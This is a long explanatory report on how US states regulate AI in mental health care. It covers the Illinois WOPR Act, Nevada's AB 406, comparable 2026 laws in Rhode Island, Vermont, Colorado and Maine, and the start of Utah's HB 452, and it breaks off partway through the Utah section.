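# Regulating therapists who use AI and regulating the chatbots people consult directly: three ways to govern AI in mental health

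## How AI reaches people in distress, and the three places law can act

In the United States, therapists use AI software to write up sessions or suggest treatments, and people in distress take their troubles directly to chatbots. This is partly because care is scarce and chatbots have no waiting list. *Responsible AI in mental healthcare* (Schoene, Mestre and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than one in five American adults had a mental illness in the past year, that 60% of psychologists in a 2022 survey had no openings for new patients, and that over 60% of rural counties have no psychiatrist. Congress has passed no comprehensive AI statute, so the states have written most of the rules, and they disagree about whom those rules should cover.

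### Four routes

In one route, the client talks to a human therapist while AI software transcribes the session, drafts the clinical note or proposes a diagnosis. *Governing AI for Mental Health* (Aldhalimi, 2026) cites a survey in which 56% of 1,742 psychologists had used AI in their practice at least once in the previous year. Some of these tools are built into the electronic record systems that hospitals buy, so clinicians may not know which ones are running, and clients may know even less.

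A therapy chatbot is a chatbot that a company offers specifically for mental-health support or treatment. The user talks to the software, which a clinician may or may not have helped design.

A companion chatbot can sustain a human-like relationship with a user over many conversations. The example that recurs in American lawsuits is Character.AI, where people talk with invented characters. The editorial *When Compliance Is Not Safety* lists the features that distinguish these products from task-oriented assistants: simulated empathy, memory of earlier conversations and emotional continuity.

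General assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini handle many kinds of tasks, so people can end up using one for mental-health support without having looked for it. Someone who asks an assistant to fix a spreadsheet in the afternoon can ask it that night whether things will get better.

These routes differ mainly in what a company offers, and much less in the technology. The same language model can run all four. The developer trains the model, the operator offers a chatbot that runs on it, and one company can be both, as OpenAI is with ChatGPT. Because the technology can be the same, a company can easily move a product from one route to another by relabelling it. *Governing AI in Mental Health* (Shumate, Rozenblit and colleagues, 2025) warns that a company could call its product a wellness tool or a companion and so escape a law that names only therapy.

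Suppose a 19-year-old in Illinois writes at 2 a.m. that life feels pointless. If the message goes to a therapist through a clinic's portal, it probably waits until morning, and software may flag it or draft a reply for the therapist to check. A therapy chatbot answers at once, and its designers presumably planned for such messages. A companion chatbot answers in character, perhaps with weeks of earlier conversation in its memory. A general assistant also answers at once, perhaps in the same chat where it helped with a college essay an hour earlier.

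Three details of the case matter later. The writer is an adult, so rules that protect only minors do not apply. The sentence could come from someone having a bad week or someone close to suicide. Many laws require a chatbot to follow a crisis protocol when a user expresses suicidal thoughts, usually by referring them to a crisis line, but it is not clear that "life feels pointless" triggers one. The case is also in Illinois, which has limited therapists' use of AI and banned AI therapy without a licensed professional.

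### How professional licensing works

An occupational licence is a credential that a government, usually a state, requires people to have to do certain jobs. According to the National Conference of State Legislatures' *The State of Occupational Licensing*, legislatures set the requirements (education, training, tests) and authorise boards to license applicants and oversee compliance.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Clinical Psychologist Licensing Act* is a typical licensing law. It protects the title of psychologist, so nobody without a licence may present themselves to the public as one or describe their services with words like "psychological". It also reserves certain activities, called the scope of practice, for licence holders. For clinical psychologists, these include the independent evaluation, diagnosis and treatment of mental, emotional and behavioural disorders, including psychotherapy.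 A state department issues the licences, and its head appoints a licensing and disciplinary board.

The act exempts clergy who counsel people and unlicensed people who help in self-help groups, as long as none of them pose as psychologists. So much talk about distress has always taken place outside licensing. In *Chiles v. Salazar* (2026), a U.S. Supreme Court case about Colorado's ban on "conversion therapy" for minors, the state likewise conceded that life coaches could lawfully give the advice it forbade licensed counsellors to give.

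Discipline usually starts with a complaint. In Colorado, as the Court described the system, a complaint to the board triggers a review that can end in a fine, probation or loss of the licence. Nobody has to prove an injury, whereas to win a malpractice suit, a client must show that the professional breached a duty of care and that the breach caused harm.

*Chiles* puts some pressure on this system. The justices held, eight to one, that Colorado's ban, as applied to a counsellor who only talks, regulates speech by viewpoint, and that the lower courts had reviewed it too leniently. Bloomberg Government's *Conversion Therapy Ruling Raises Challenges for State Regulation* (2026) reported that the ruling raises questions about how far licensing boards can police harmful practices that consist of speech. Justice Kagan, who agreed with the result, wrote that a viewpoint-neutral law would pose a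 different and harder question. A rule against letting software treat clients does not depend on what a therapist believes, so it looks closer to the neutral kind of law Kagan described, but the Court has not decided that.

Licensing binds people and not software because it assumes a person with a degree and an exam result who can lose a livelihood. Even the Illinois provision on businesses depends on individual licences, since a company may not offer clinical psychological services unless everyone in it who provides them is licensed. A state that wants to reach the software therefore has to go through the professional who uses it or the company that offers it. Pennsylvania is suing the maker of Character.AI, which it accuses of practising medicine without a licence. Legislators in Idaho and Iowa went further in 2026 and proposed licensing AI clinical services themselves, with a board to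 supervise them. Both legislatures adjourned without passing the idea, according to Manatt Health's *Health AI Policy Tracker*.

The states hold this power for historical reasons. In *Dent v. West Virginia* (1889), the Supreme Court accepted that a state may license physicians to protect public health and safety. The Heritage Foundation's *A Brief History of Occupational Licensing* recounts that the Court went on to uphold licensing in many other occupations as part of the states' "police power", their general authority over health, safety and welfare. The LSU Law Center's *Licensure Issues* gives the practical argument that medicine was very local, so local regulators could supervise it better. It also describes licensing as trade regulation, with each licensed group trying to widen its territory at the expense of others. A law that reserves therapy for licensed humans therefore protects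 the profession as well as its clients.

Federal agencies have authority over consumer protection, medical devices and health data, but Aldhalimi argues that federal action cannot displace the states' control over scope of practice. As a result, rules vary by state, and a single therapist can be subject to more than one state's rules, since an interstate compact in effect in 43 jurisdictions lets psychologists see clients across state lines.

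### Three points of intervention

A **provider rule** governs licensed professionals, including how they may use AI with clients. Colorado and Maine passed such rules in 2026. Both allow AI for administrative or supplementary support, forbid it from conducting therapeutic communication with clients or making independent therapeutic decisions, and require the professional to review any treatment plan it generates. States often also ban unlicensed practice, which means offering a service reserved by law for licence holders, and this ban can apply to companies as well as individuals. For example, Vermont's 2026 law bars any entity from offering mental-health services to the public, with or without AI, unless a mental-health professional provides them or the work is part of an approved study.

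Licensing boards and state departments enforce provider rules, and a board can punish a breach even if nobody was harmed. But they can act only against a licence holder or someone who offers therapy, and only if somebody notices the breach, which is difficult because clients seldom see the software. Boards also consist largely of practising clinicians and members of the public, and Aldhalimi doubts that they have the technical expertise to judge whether a use of AI broke the rules. In the 2 a.m. case, a provider rule covers the therapist's portal, and an unlicensed-practice ban may cover the therapy chatbot. These rules mostly don't cover a companion or general assistant that never offers therapy.

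**Product liability** is the law under which a maker pays for injury caused by a defective product or a missing warning. It applies to developers and operators whatever they call the chatbot, so it could in principle cover a companion or a general assistant as easily as a therapy app. But it applies after harm has occurred, and the injured person, or the family of someone who has died, has to sue for a court to enforce it. The threat of damages may push companies towards safer designs before harm occurs, but only if they expect to lose.

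A plaintiff needs an injury, evidence of what the chatbot wrote, proof that a defect caused the injury, and a court that will treat a chatbot as a product. A federal district court did so in May 2025, as *Who bears liability when AI gives bad prescribing advice* notes, but the case settled before any appeals court reviewed it. Legislatures could resolve the question by statute but so far mostly have not. Manatt Health counted about 20 state bills on AI liability in 2026, none enacted by the summer. A Louisiana bill that would have classified chatbots as products failed. Other proposals would protect developers. Shumate and colleagues describe a North Carolina bill that would make them immune and leave clinicians with all the liability.

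If the 19-year-old comes through the night unharmed, product liability has nothing to work on, however bad the reply was.

A **developer duty** is a legal requirement that a developer or operator maintain safeguards before anyone shows harm. The usual ones are a notice that the user is talking to a machine and a crisis protocol. By Manatt Health's count, eleven states enacted twelve chatbot laws in 2026 up to the summer. Ten of the twelve require operators to detect signs of self-harm, suicidal thoughts or a similar crisis and respond, for example by referring the user to the 988 crisis line. Attorneys general and consumer-protection agencies enforce most developer duties. Some statutes add a private right of action, which lets the injured person sue in addition to the state.

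A developer duty depends on its definitions. If a statute covers "companion" chatbots, someone has to decide whether a general assistant with a long memory is one. The duty also depends on detection that works on ambiguous sentences, and on a regulator who can check whether it does. *When Compliance Is Not Safety* argues that current regulation favours disclosures and internal policy documents over evidence of how a system behaves with a distressed adolescent late at night. An operator's chatbot could still give a poor reply even with a good protocol on file.

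### Where the relevant law comes from

Most of the law that affects these four routes was not written with mental health in mind. The best evidence is the 50-state review by Shumate and colleagues, who searched a legislative database on 19 May 2025 for bills introduced since January 2022 that paired AI terms with health terms. They found 793. After they removed irrelevant bills, duplicates and superseded versions, 143 remained that could affect AI in mental health, and only 28 of those explicitly mentioned mental health.

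The other 115 bills came from neighbouring fields such as general health care, data privacy and broad AI regulation. The reviewers judged that 79 of them had foreseeable consequences for mental-health services and 36 had only incidental ones. They put a Rhode Island bill on "high-risk" AI in important decisions, including those about health care, in the first group although it never mentions mental health. They put a Missouri bill with general definitions and liability rules for AI in the second. The 28 bills that explicitly address mental health include a New Jersey bill against advertising an AI system as a licensed mental-health professional.

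Only 20 of the 143 bills had become law, in 11 states, and only three of the explicit ones had, in Utah and New York. Few bills had provisions that match the three points of intervention. Seventeen gave licensing boards a role, 16 dealt with malpractice or liability, and 8 required planning for a suicidal crisis. Disclosure or consent requirements, which are easier to write, appeared in 96.

The review's search ended before Illinois enacted its law in August 2025, so the review counts that law only as a bill. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The Chatbot Moment* (2026) lists five states that enacted chatbot-specific laws during 2025 (California, New York, New Hampshire, Utah and Maine), not counting the twelve from 2026. The share of law that deals with chatbots directly has surely grown since the search. The reviewers caution that their counts measure legislative activity, not the strength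 of the legislation, and their keywords missed some relevant bills, including the North Carolina one on immunity. Manatt Health's newer totals, over 280 bills and 33 laws in 2026, are not comparable with the review's 143 because they cover AI across health care, including how insurers review claims.

### The displacement objection

Critics of provider rules and therapy bans worry that restricting therapists and therapy chatbots will displace people who want help to companion chatbots or general assistants. Fewer rules apply there, so the law would leave these people less protected.

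Aldhalimi makes a version of this point about states that regulate only clinicians, where patients can leave the clinic and use an unregulated chatbot. The objection combines two claims that involve different mechanisms. The first is that limits on therapists' own use of AI push people away. This requires a rule about the therapist's software to change where the client goes, perhaps because a therapist with less help sees fewer people or charges more. The second is that bans on therapy chatbots push people away, because a product leaves the state and its users open something else. In the Illinois example, the first claim concerns a 19-year-old whose therapist has become harder to see, and the second concerns one whose app no longer works.

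## Illinois: a licensing law that limits therapists and bans unlicensed AI therapy

Illinois put both restrictions that worry these critics into one short statute, the *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act* (Public Act 104-0054), which took effect in August 2025. Szoke, Pridgen and Held (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Mental Health Services Under Illinois Public Act 104‐0054*, call it the first American state statute to explicitly define and regulate AI in psychotherapy, though Nevada's law, which also limits clinicians, had taken effect a month earlier.

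### Two rules for two groups

Under Section 20(a), no individual, corporation or entity may "provide, advertise, or otherwise offer" therapy or psychotherapy services to the public in Illinois unless a licensed professional conducts them. This is an ordinary ban on unlicensed practice that expressly includes services offered through "Internet-based artificial intelligence". It would also apply to a person without a licence who opened a therapy office.

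Sections 15 and 20(b) apply only to licensed professionals and limit what they may do with AI. The act's list includes psychologists, social workers, counsellors, marriage and family therapists, some addiction counsellors, music therapists and advanced practice psychiatric nurses. It leaves out physicians, which creates a problem for psychiatrists.

A company can't make a therapy chatbot lawful in Illinois by putting a licence holder, such as a psychologist, in charge of it. Section 20(a) requires a licence holder to conduct the therapy, and supervising a chatbot may not count. Even if it did, section 20(b) forbids the licence holder to let the software communicate therapeutically with clients.

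### What a therapist may do with AI

The act sorts a therapist's tasks into three categories. *Administrative support* covers scheduling, reminders, billing, insurance claims and messages about logistics that contain no therapeutic advice. *Supplementary support* covers keeping client records, including therapy notes, and finding outside resources or referrals. It also covers analysing anonymised data to track progress, as long as the professional reviews it. *Therapeutic communication* is any interaction in a clinical or professional setting that is intended to diagnose, treat or address someone's mental, emotional or behavioural concerns. The act's examples include reassurance and empathy, so even a short message telling a client that their week sounds hard probably counts.

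A professional may use AI for administrative and supplementary support, but keeps full responsibility for everything the system produces and for its use of data. The professional may not allow AI to:

1. make independent therapeutic decisions;
2. carry on therapeutic communication with clients directly;
3. produce recommendations or treatment plans that the professional doesn't review and approve;
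4. detect emotions or mental states.

The third ban doesn't apply if a therapist reviews and approves the plan. The fourth ban has no such exception, and the act doesn't define "detect". The fourth ban clearly covers software that estimates depression from a client's voice, and it might cover a program that searches session notes for the word "hopeless".

The wording is inconsistent in places. Administrative support must "not involve communication", yet the list beneath that phrase includes drafting communications. As Representative Bob Morgan introduced it, the Illinois General Assembly's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act* (2025) had a single support category that excluded only *therapeutic* communication. The inconsistency probably arose when legislators split that category in two. The original bill also lacked the ban on detecting emotions and the consent rule.

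The consent rule applies when a therapist records or transcribes a session and uses AI for supplementary support, such as drafting notes from the transcript. The therapist must first tell the client in writing that AI will be used and for what specific purpose, and the client must agree in writing. The client can withdraw consent later. Accepting broad terms of use or closing a pop-up window doesn't count as consent. The rule doesn't apply if there is no recording or transcript. Szoke and colleagues give the example of software that graphs progress from anonymised questionnaire scores. The four bans apply even if the client consents.

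Szoke and colleagues, who work in psychiatry at Rush University Medical Center in Chicago, discuss uses that don't fit clearly into one of the law's categories. For example, if software writes a session summary for the client that includes the homework the therapist set, it is unclear whether the summary is a record or therapeutic communication, and whether quoting the therapist word for word makes a difference. They also cite research on text messages that ask clients whether they have done their therapy homework. The messages were associated with better completion only when clients who replied received praise, which is the part that most resembles therapeutic communication. A clinic that automated the messages without the praise would face less legal risk, but the messages probably wouldn't work.

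### The 2 a.m. message under the act

Software that scans messages in a therapist's portal and alerts the therapist to phrases such as "life feels pointless" could save a life, but it may be illegal in Illinois. If the alert counts as detecting a mental state, it is illegal even if the client consents and the therapist reviews it. Szoke and colleagues place such safety alerts in a legal grey area. They also ask whether labelling a patient as possibly in need of a risk assessment is an independent therapeutic decision. This second concern seems weaker, because the therapist still decides how to respond to the alert.

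The act is also unclear on whether software may draft a therapist's replies. It allows AI only for tasks that involve no therapeutic communication, and a consoling reply is therapeutic communication. But the ban on *unreviewed* recommendations implies that reviewed ones are lawful. A cautious clinic would let the software draft a message with the opening hours and a crisis line's number, since logistics and referrals are on the permitted lists, and would have the therapist write any consoling reply.

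A company that offers a therapy chatbot to the 19-year-old clearly breaks section 20(a), whatever the quality of the reply. The app Ash has withdrawn from Illinois. The ban applies even to chatbots approved by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the federal agency that vets medical devices. Aldhalimi objects that the act treats a vetted device as no safer than an unvetted one. Users don't break the law by opening such an app, since the ban applies to whoever provides or offers the service.

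The act does not mention companion chatbots, and an operator can argue that it sells friendship or fiction, not therapy. That argument is harder to make if the character calls itself a therapist, because section 20(a) also covers advertising and offering therapy.

Whether the act covers a general assistant depends on which phrase one starts with. It defines therapy services as "services provided to diagnose, treat, or improve" a person's mental or behavioural health, and "improve" could cover a breathing exercise or advice about sleep. Section 20(a) bans providing therapy as well as advertising it, so a company could be in breach without ever using the word "therapy". The purpose clause also lists "unregulated artificial intelligence systems" among the providers from which the act protects consumers.

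There are also good arguments that the ban in section 20(a) doesn't cover general-purpose chatbots. "Provided to" suggests a purpose, and a company that sells an assistant for all kinds of tasks doesn't provide it in order to improve anyone's mental health. The act also exempts self-help materials and educational resources that are open to the public and "do not purport to offer therapy". A chatbot that answers one person's messages isn't much like a self-help book, but an operator whose assistant tells users it isn't a therapist has a fair claim to the exemption. The definition of "therapeutic communication" gives weaker support. It requires a clinical or professional setting, which a student's bedroom is not, but the act uses the term to limit what therapists may hand over to software, and the term doesn't appear in section 20(a). At most, the definition suggests that legislators had clinics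 in mind.

The narrow reading seems more likely to prevail. If "improve" were read broadly, a yoga teacher who promised a calmer mind would be practising therapy without a licence, and a court would want to avoid that. Aldhalimi also assumes the narrow reading, and classes Illinois as a state that regulates clinical practice but not consumer tools used outside the clinic. But the act's text is ambiguous, and the Illinois Department of Financial and Professional Regulation, which enforces it, would have to choose a reading before it could pursue the maker of a general assistant.

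### The missing physicians

Morgan's original bill listed licensed physicians among the professionals it covered. The enacted list includes any other professional whom the state authorises to provide therapy, "except for a physician", so the limits in section 20(b) don't apply to psychiatrists, who are physicians. Aldhalimi points out that a psychologist and a psychiatrist may see the same patient, but only the psychologist risks a penalty for using a given AI tool in the treatment. A hospital that installs one record system for both has to decide whether to turn off features for some staff. Psychiatric nurses are on the covered list, which makes the distinction even harder to explain to patients.

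Read literally, the act would forbid psychiatrists to offer psychotherapy at all, with or without AI. Section 20(a) requires a "licensed professional" to conduct any therapy offered to the public, and the act's definition of that term excludes psychiatrists. The exceptions cover religious counselling, peer support and self-help material, but not physicians. Legislators can't have intended to ban psychiatrists from offering therapy, and a court would surely avoid that reading, since physicians already hold a state licence to treat illness. If a court put physicians outside the act altogether, a psychiatrist could let a chatbot conduct therapeutic conversations with patients, subject only to medical licensing and malpractice law. If it merely counted them as qualified to offer therapy, it would still be unclear what software they may use.

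### Penalties and the enforcement record

The department can investigate any actual, alleged or suspected violation. After a hearing, it can impose a civil penalty of up to $10,000 per violation, based on the degree of harm and the circumstances. The violator has 60 days to pay. The act does not give injured clients a right to sue under it. Aldhalimi also expects therapists to face discipline by licensing boards, and malpractice claims where misuse of AI contributes to a patient's harm.

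The act doesn't define a "violation", so the maximum penalty depends on how violations are counted. For a company whose app has 500 users in Illinois, the maximum is $10,000 if offering the app is a single violation and $5 million if each user counts as a separate one. The difference may be small for a therapist with one unlawful tool.

Aldhalimi's discussion of Illinois, published almost a year after the act took effect, says the department may impose penalties but cites no case in which it has. This is weak evidence about whether the department has penalized anyone, because complaints resolved without publicity are hard to find out about. The consent rule may make complaints a little more likely, since a client who has signed a form about AI knows about the software and can complain about it. The rule doesn't help clients whose sessions aren't recorded, because they never get a form.

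### Reasons for and against

According to its purpose clause, the act is meant to ensure that qualified people deliver therapy and to protect consumers from unqualified providers. Supporters of similar bills elsewhere have given more specific reasons. Lynn Currier, who directs the Vermont chapter of the National Association of Social Workers, told VTDigger's *What's AI's place in mental health care* (2026) about chatbots that are marketed as wellness products but end up giving clinical diagnoses. Currier considers a product that behaves like therapy to be therapy, whatever its label, and argued that a disclaimer offers limited protection because people respond to a humanlike machine as if it were human even when they know better. Representative Daisy Berbeco, who introduced the Vermont bill, had the more practical concern that clinicians were already using AI without knowing which uses were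 acceptable.

Laws like these also protect therapists' jobs. Currier's association advocated for Vermont's limits, and Spurwink, a behavioural-health provider, helped to draft Maine's bill, according to an opinion piece in the Sun Journal that supported it. Protecting these jobs could help patients too. If cheap software drove down therapists' pay, fewer people would train, and patients who need a human would wait longer. But most therapists currently have more work than they can take, so a chatbot is probably more often an alternative to no help than to a therapist.

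Szoke and colleagues accept the worry about safety but oppose a blanket ban. They see it as a stopgap until there is an agreed standard of evidence, and they propose a standard modelled on the one psychologists adopted for talking therapies in the 1990s. An AI tool would need at least two randomised trials, or strong single-case studies, showing that it matches or beats an established treatment without causing harm. Its makers would have to state which patients they had tested it with and in which settings. Expert clinicians would also read a random sample from several hundred test conversations, and the tool would pass if 80% to 100% of its responses did what they were meant to do.

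The last criterion is too loose for some uses. An app that mishandles one in five mood check-ins is a nuisance, but the same error rate on messages like the one at 2 a.m. is dangerous. Szoke and colleagues also concede that the software keeps changing after the trial, and that nobody knows how small an update has to be before a company can skip retesting. Still, their standard would give good tools a way into practice, which the Illinois act does not.

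They also complain that the act has no explicit exemption for research, so a team that wants to find out whether a therapy chatbot is safe might break the law by testing one. Aldhalimi worries more about ordinary clinicians, who have to judge whether a tool is lawful, often with no training in it, and who may give up even the permitted uses. A workforce that is already short of people would then lose some of the time AI could save.

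### What four states copied and changed in 2026

Rhode Island, Vermont, Colorado and Maine all passed laws in 2026 that borrow from Illinois, and all four moved away from it somewhere.

| State | Who may not offer therapy without a licensed human | May AI talk therapeutically with clients? | Physicians | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois | Anyone | No | Left out | State department, up to $10,000 per violation |
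| Rhode Island | Anyone | Yes, in an established relationship and with consent | Covered | State health office investigates; stated penalties only for confidentiality breaches |
| Vermont | Corporations and entities | Yes, if the professional reviews and approves the service | Covered | Attorney general, private lawsuits, professional discipline |
| Colorado | No such ban, but nobody may claim that AI provides psychotherapy | Only while the therapist takes part live | Apparently covered | Professional discipline and consumer-protection law |
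| Maine | Anyone | No | Apparently covered | Unfair-trade-practice law and licensing boards |

The Rhode Island General Assembly's *Oversight of Artificial Intelligence Technology in Mental Health Care Act* (2026) repeats the Illinois ban on offering therapy almost word for word, but it limits therapy to services that "diagnose or treat", leaving out "improve". That excludes the yoga teacher and makes a general assistant less likely to be covered. The Vermont General Assembly's *An act relating to regulating the use of artificial intelligence* (2026) narrows the definition differently, to services that involve both therapeutic communications and therapeutic decisions, meaning final clinical determinations about diagnosis or treatment. A general assistant that consoles someone makes no such determination, although Vermont's definition of therapeutic communication, unlike that of Illinois,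 doesn't require a clinical setting.

Colorado departed furthest from the model. According to the bill tracker BillTrack50, an earlier version made it illegal for any entity to offer psychotherapy unless a regulated professional provided it. The enacted text, the Colorado General Assembly's *Restrictions on the Use of Artificial Intelligence Relating to Psychotherapy Services*, omits that ban and restricts claims instead. Nobody may state or imply in an AI system's advertising, interface or outputs that it provides psychotherapy, that its output is equivalent to a licensed person's services, or that its users have the confidentiality of a therapist's client. Because the rule covers outputs, a chatbot that tells the 19-year-old "I'm your therapist" puts its operator in breach even if the marketing made no such claim. The rule still allows a chatbot to give the same advice without these claims.

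Rules for clinicians are looser almost everywhere else than in Illinois. A therapist in Colorado may bring AI into a conversation with a client as long as all three take part in real time; reading the transcript afterwards isn't enough. Rhode Island allows therapeutic contact between software and client once the professional has agreed to treat the client and the client has consented. Vermont doesn't use the three categories and allows any tool that complies with federal health-privacy law, provided the professional reviews and approves the services. It also makes "prohibited use" of AI unprofessional conduct, but the section that phrase refers to bans only offers by corporations and entities, so clinicians have to infer what a prohibited use would be.

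None of these three laws contains the Illinois ban on detecting emotions or mental states, and neither does the Maine Legislature's *An Act to Regulate the Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) as first introduced. A clinic in those states therefore faces much less legal risk from an alert about a worrying message. Colorado's act also settles several of the questions that Szoke and colleagues raised. It treats intake questionnaires, mood rating scales and symptom tracking as supplementary support. It also exempts tools for session summaries and homework if they don't diagnose or treat and state clearly that they are no substitute for clinical care.

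Illinois holds therapists responsible for all of an AI system's output. In Rhode Island, clinicians are responsible for their clinical judgement and reasonable oversight, but not for algorithms or outputs that the vendor controls. Colorado's consumer-protection provisions impose no liability on therapists for defects attributable to the developer or deployer.

All four states also addressed the physician problem in some way. Vermont names physicians, and Rhode Island covers anyone with a state licence, credential or certification to provide therapy. Colorado's limits apply to anyone who may lawfully provide psychotherapy, but its new disciplinary clause covers only people under the state's mental-health licensing article. Maine's bill listed psychiatrists, and the legislature's record of the law, which the governor signed on 13 April 2026, shows new sections in the licensing chapters for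 physicians, psychologists, social workers and nurses.

The Rhode Island, Vermont and Colorado acts exempt research, as did Maine's original bill. Three of the four states also made some room for FDA-reviewed tools. Rhode Island exempts them outright, and Vermont requires a professional to prescribe or recommend them. Colorado's exemption covers only tools that don't diagnose or treat mental-health disorders, which seems to rule out most devices that companies would submit to the FDA.

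Rhode Island added a provision that Illinois lacks. If a client brings up their use of AI software, the professional may discuss it and offer guidance, and must explain its risks and limits. This gives therapists a clear role when clients are already talking to a chatbot between appointments, though it doesn't regulate the software. Enforcement is the state's weak point because its act specifies penalties only for breaches of confidentiality, so a company that offers AI therapy there breaks the law but faces no stated fine.

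### Why the counts differ

*States crack down on AI therapy* (Pluribus News, 2025) reported three new state laws and called two of them, in Illinois and Nevada, bans. *5 states restrict AI therapy chatbots in 2026* (Becker's Behavioral Health, 2026) added Colorado, Maine, Rhode Island, Tennessee and Vermont, for a total of seven. *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (Ruder, 2026) listed the same seven in November. A wellness app's page, *state laws on ai therapy and mental-health chatbots* (Moen, 2026), listed six in October, including Utah but not Colorado or Maine.

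Much of the disagreement is about which laws to count. Moen lists only laws aimed at AI therapy or mental-health chatbots whose official text was available. Utah's law fits those criteria, although it regulates therapy chatbots without banning them. Becker's lists restrictions and describes Colorado's law as a ban on AI therapy chatbots, which the enacted text doesn't support. The Colorado House Democrats, who backed the law, encouraged this mistake by announcing that it makes sure a licensed human delivers psychotherapy.

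Tennessee's law, like Colorado's, regulates claims. According to Becker's, it forbids anyone to develop or deploy an AI system that presents itself as a qualified mental-health professional. Hooper Lundy's *Nebraska and Maine Pass Laws Addressing Chatbots and Mental Health* describes a similar rule in Nebraska, which bars a conversational AI service from representing itself as designed to provide professional mental-health care. Nebraska is on none of these lists. The states that forbid companies to offer AI therapy to the public without a licensed human are Illinois, Nevada, Maine, Rhode Island and Vermont.

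## Nevada, Utah and Pennsylvania: rules aimed at the therapy chatbot

Illinois treats a therapy chatbot as an unlicensed provider. Three other states have dealt with chatbot operators more directly. Utah wrote consumer-protection rules for therapy chatbots in March 2025 and left the products on the market. Nevada banned the chatbots a few months later, along with certain claims about AI. Pennsylvania went to court in 2026 under a licensing law written for human doctors.

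### Nevada's two bans

The Nevada Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 406* (2025) took effect on 1 July 2025. Its main section applies to any "artificial intelligence provider", which means anyone who operates or provides an AI system. That includes companies behind general assistants as well as therapy apps.

Such a provider may not state or imply that its system can give professional mental or behavioural health care, that people can talk to it to get such care, or that it is a therapist, counsellor, psychiatrist or doctor. The ban also covers any "component, feature, avatar or embodiment" of the system, which fits a platform like Character.AI, where millions of characters run on one company's software. The provider also may not "knowingly cause or program" the system to make these claims in conversation.

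The word "knowingly" probably protects a company whose assistant once invents a counselling degree, because language models make things up without the company intending it. That protection weakens if a regulator sends the company the transcript and the company changes nothing.

The second ban prohibits a provider from making available in Nevada a system that is "specifically programmed" to provide a service or experience that would count as professional mental or behavioural health care if a human provided it. An app that treats depression breaks this ban even if every screen states that no human is involved. The word "experience" also makes it harder for a company to argue that its product only simulates therapy.

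NASW Nevada's *AI regulation in Nevada*, a guide for the state's social workers, lists chatbots posing as therapists under the second ban. They fit better under the first, because a character that calls itself a therapist makes a false claim even if it only makes small talk. The second ban fits apps that provide care, including an unlabelled app that takes users through a course of treatment.

Nevada's maximum penalty is $15,000 per violation, compared with $10,000 in Illinois, and the state's Division of Public and Behavioral Health has to sue to recover it. The bill doesn't specify how to count violations. The same maximum applies to a human who uses the title of therapist or counsellor without a credential.

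The bill exempts any "advertisement, statement or representation" about self-help products that don't purport to offer professional care. Read literally, this covers the advertising but not the product, so a company can't exempt an app built to treat anxiety by calling it self-help. The only other exception is for administrative software that clinicians use, with none for research, devices the FDA has reviewed, or tools that have done well in trials.

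Reason Foundation's *Nevada's ban on AI therapists highlights regulation based on fear* argues that the law could prematurely deny residents a safe and effective treatment. It also reports that the bill began as a narrow ban on AI counselling in public schools. The criticism is fair to the text of the law, since no amount of evidence would make a therapy chatbot lawful in Nevada, but whether residents are losing an effective treatment depends on the product.

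### Nevada's clinicians and schools

Nevada bars clinicians from using AI "in connection with" providing care directly to a patient, except for administrative support such as scheduling, billing and managing session notes. They must check the accuracy of anything the software produces for bills or session notes. Unlike the Illinois law, Nevada's covers psychiatrists, and it has no consent rule. A clinician who breaks these limits commits unprofessional conduct and faces the licensing board, not the $15,000 penalty. Software that scans a clinic's messages for signs of despair is legally risky here too, because that task is hard to describe as administrative.

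Public schools, including charter schools, may not use AI to do the mental-health work of a counsellor, psychologist or social worker. Staff may use it for administration, or under a policy that the state's Department of Education has to write. The policy must include a way for the department to examine whether the software is accurate and effective. Schools are therefore the only setting in the bill where evidence about a tool could affect how people use it. The rule doesn't cover pupils who use a general assistant on a phone.

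### Why "specifically programmed" leaves out most general assistants

A general assistant that talks with an unhappy person for an hour may well provide something that would be professional care if a human did it. But the second ban depends on what the developer built the system to do, and developers train general assistants to handle almost any request, including conversations about hopelessness. If being able to have such conversations were enough to trigger the ban, "specifically" would add nothing to the sentence, and courts usually try to give each word in a statute some effect. Wilson Sonsini's *Nevada Passes Law Limiting AI Use for Mental and Behavioral Healthcare* (2025), a law firm's summary, similarly paraphrases the ban as covering systems "designed to provide" such services.

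A few lines of instructions can change whether a chatbot is legal. A company that instructs the model behind a general assistant to run a weekly session, ask about mood and set an exercise has probably programmed a system specifically to provide care. The general assistant and the company's product might give the same reply to "life feels pointless", but only the company's product would be illegal.

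A regulator could still argue that the ban covers general assistants, because developers also train them to respond well to people in distress, and that could count as specific programming. The argument is weak if the training teaches the assistant to refer people to a crisis line, since a referral isn't treatment. It is stronger if the company offers a separate mode or persona for emotional support. Either way, the incentive is slightly perverse, because a company that works hard on these conversations is more likely to fall under the ban than one that ignores them.

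The bill is harder to apply to companion platforms, because users often write the characters. It prohibits a provider from making such a system available but doesn't specify who must have programmed it. A character that a user has set up as a psychotherapist could therefore put the platform's operator in breach, though a fantasy character who listens kindly to people's troubles probably couldn't.

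For the 19-year-old at 2 a.m., the law is clearer in Nevada than in Illinois. The therapy chatbot is illegal, and the general assistant is legal as long as its maker doesn't promote it as a source of care. This worries the critics who predict displacement. The bill's one provision for people who will use an assistant anyway requires the division to publish educational material on how to find professional care, on free or low-cost help in a crisis, and on good practice for anyone who turns to AI with a mental-health problem.

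Tennessee's 2026 law on claims, SB 1580, roughly matches Nevada's first ban but does not include the second. A therapy app that has to leave Nevada could therefore stay in Tennessee if it changed its marketing.

A rule like Tennessee's is hard to apply to private conversations. If a model tells a user that it is a psychologist, the state would have to argue that the statement is the company's representation. Nevada's bill expressly covers that situation, subject to a "knowingly" condition, and Colorado's act covers a system's outputs without that condition.

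### Utah keeps the therapy chatbot legal

The Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Amendments* (2025), known as HB 452, regulates any "mental health chatbot". A system counts as one if it uses generative AI to hold conversations similar to the confidential ones a person would have with a licensed therapist, and if its supplier represents, or a reasonable person would believe, that it can provide therapy or help someone manage or treat a mental-health condition. The definition excludes technology that only gives scripted output, such as a meditation app that plays recordings, or that only connects people with a human therapist (see also the Future of Privacy Forum's *Overview of Utah's 2025 Enacted AI Legislation*, 2025).

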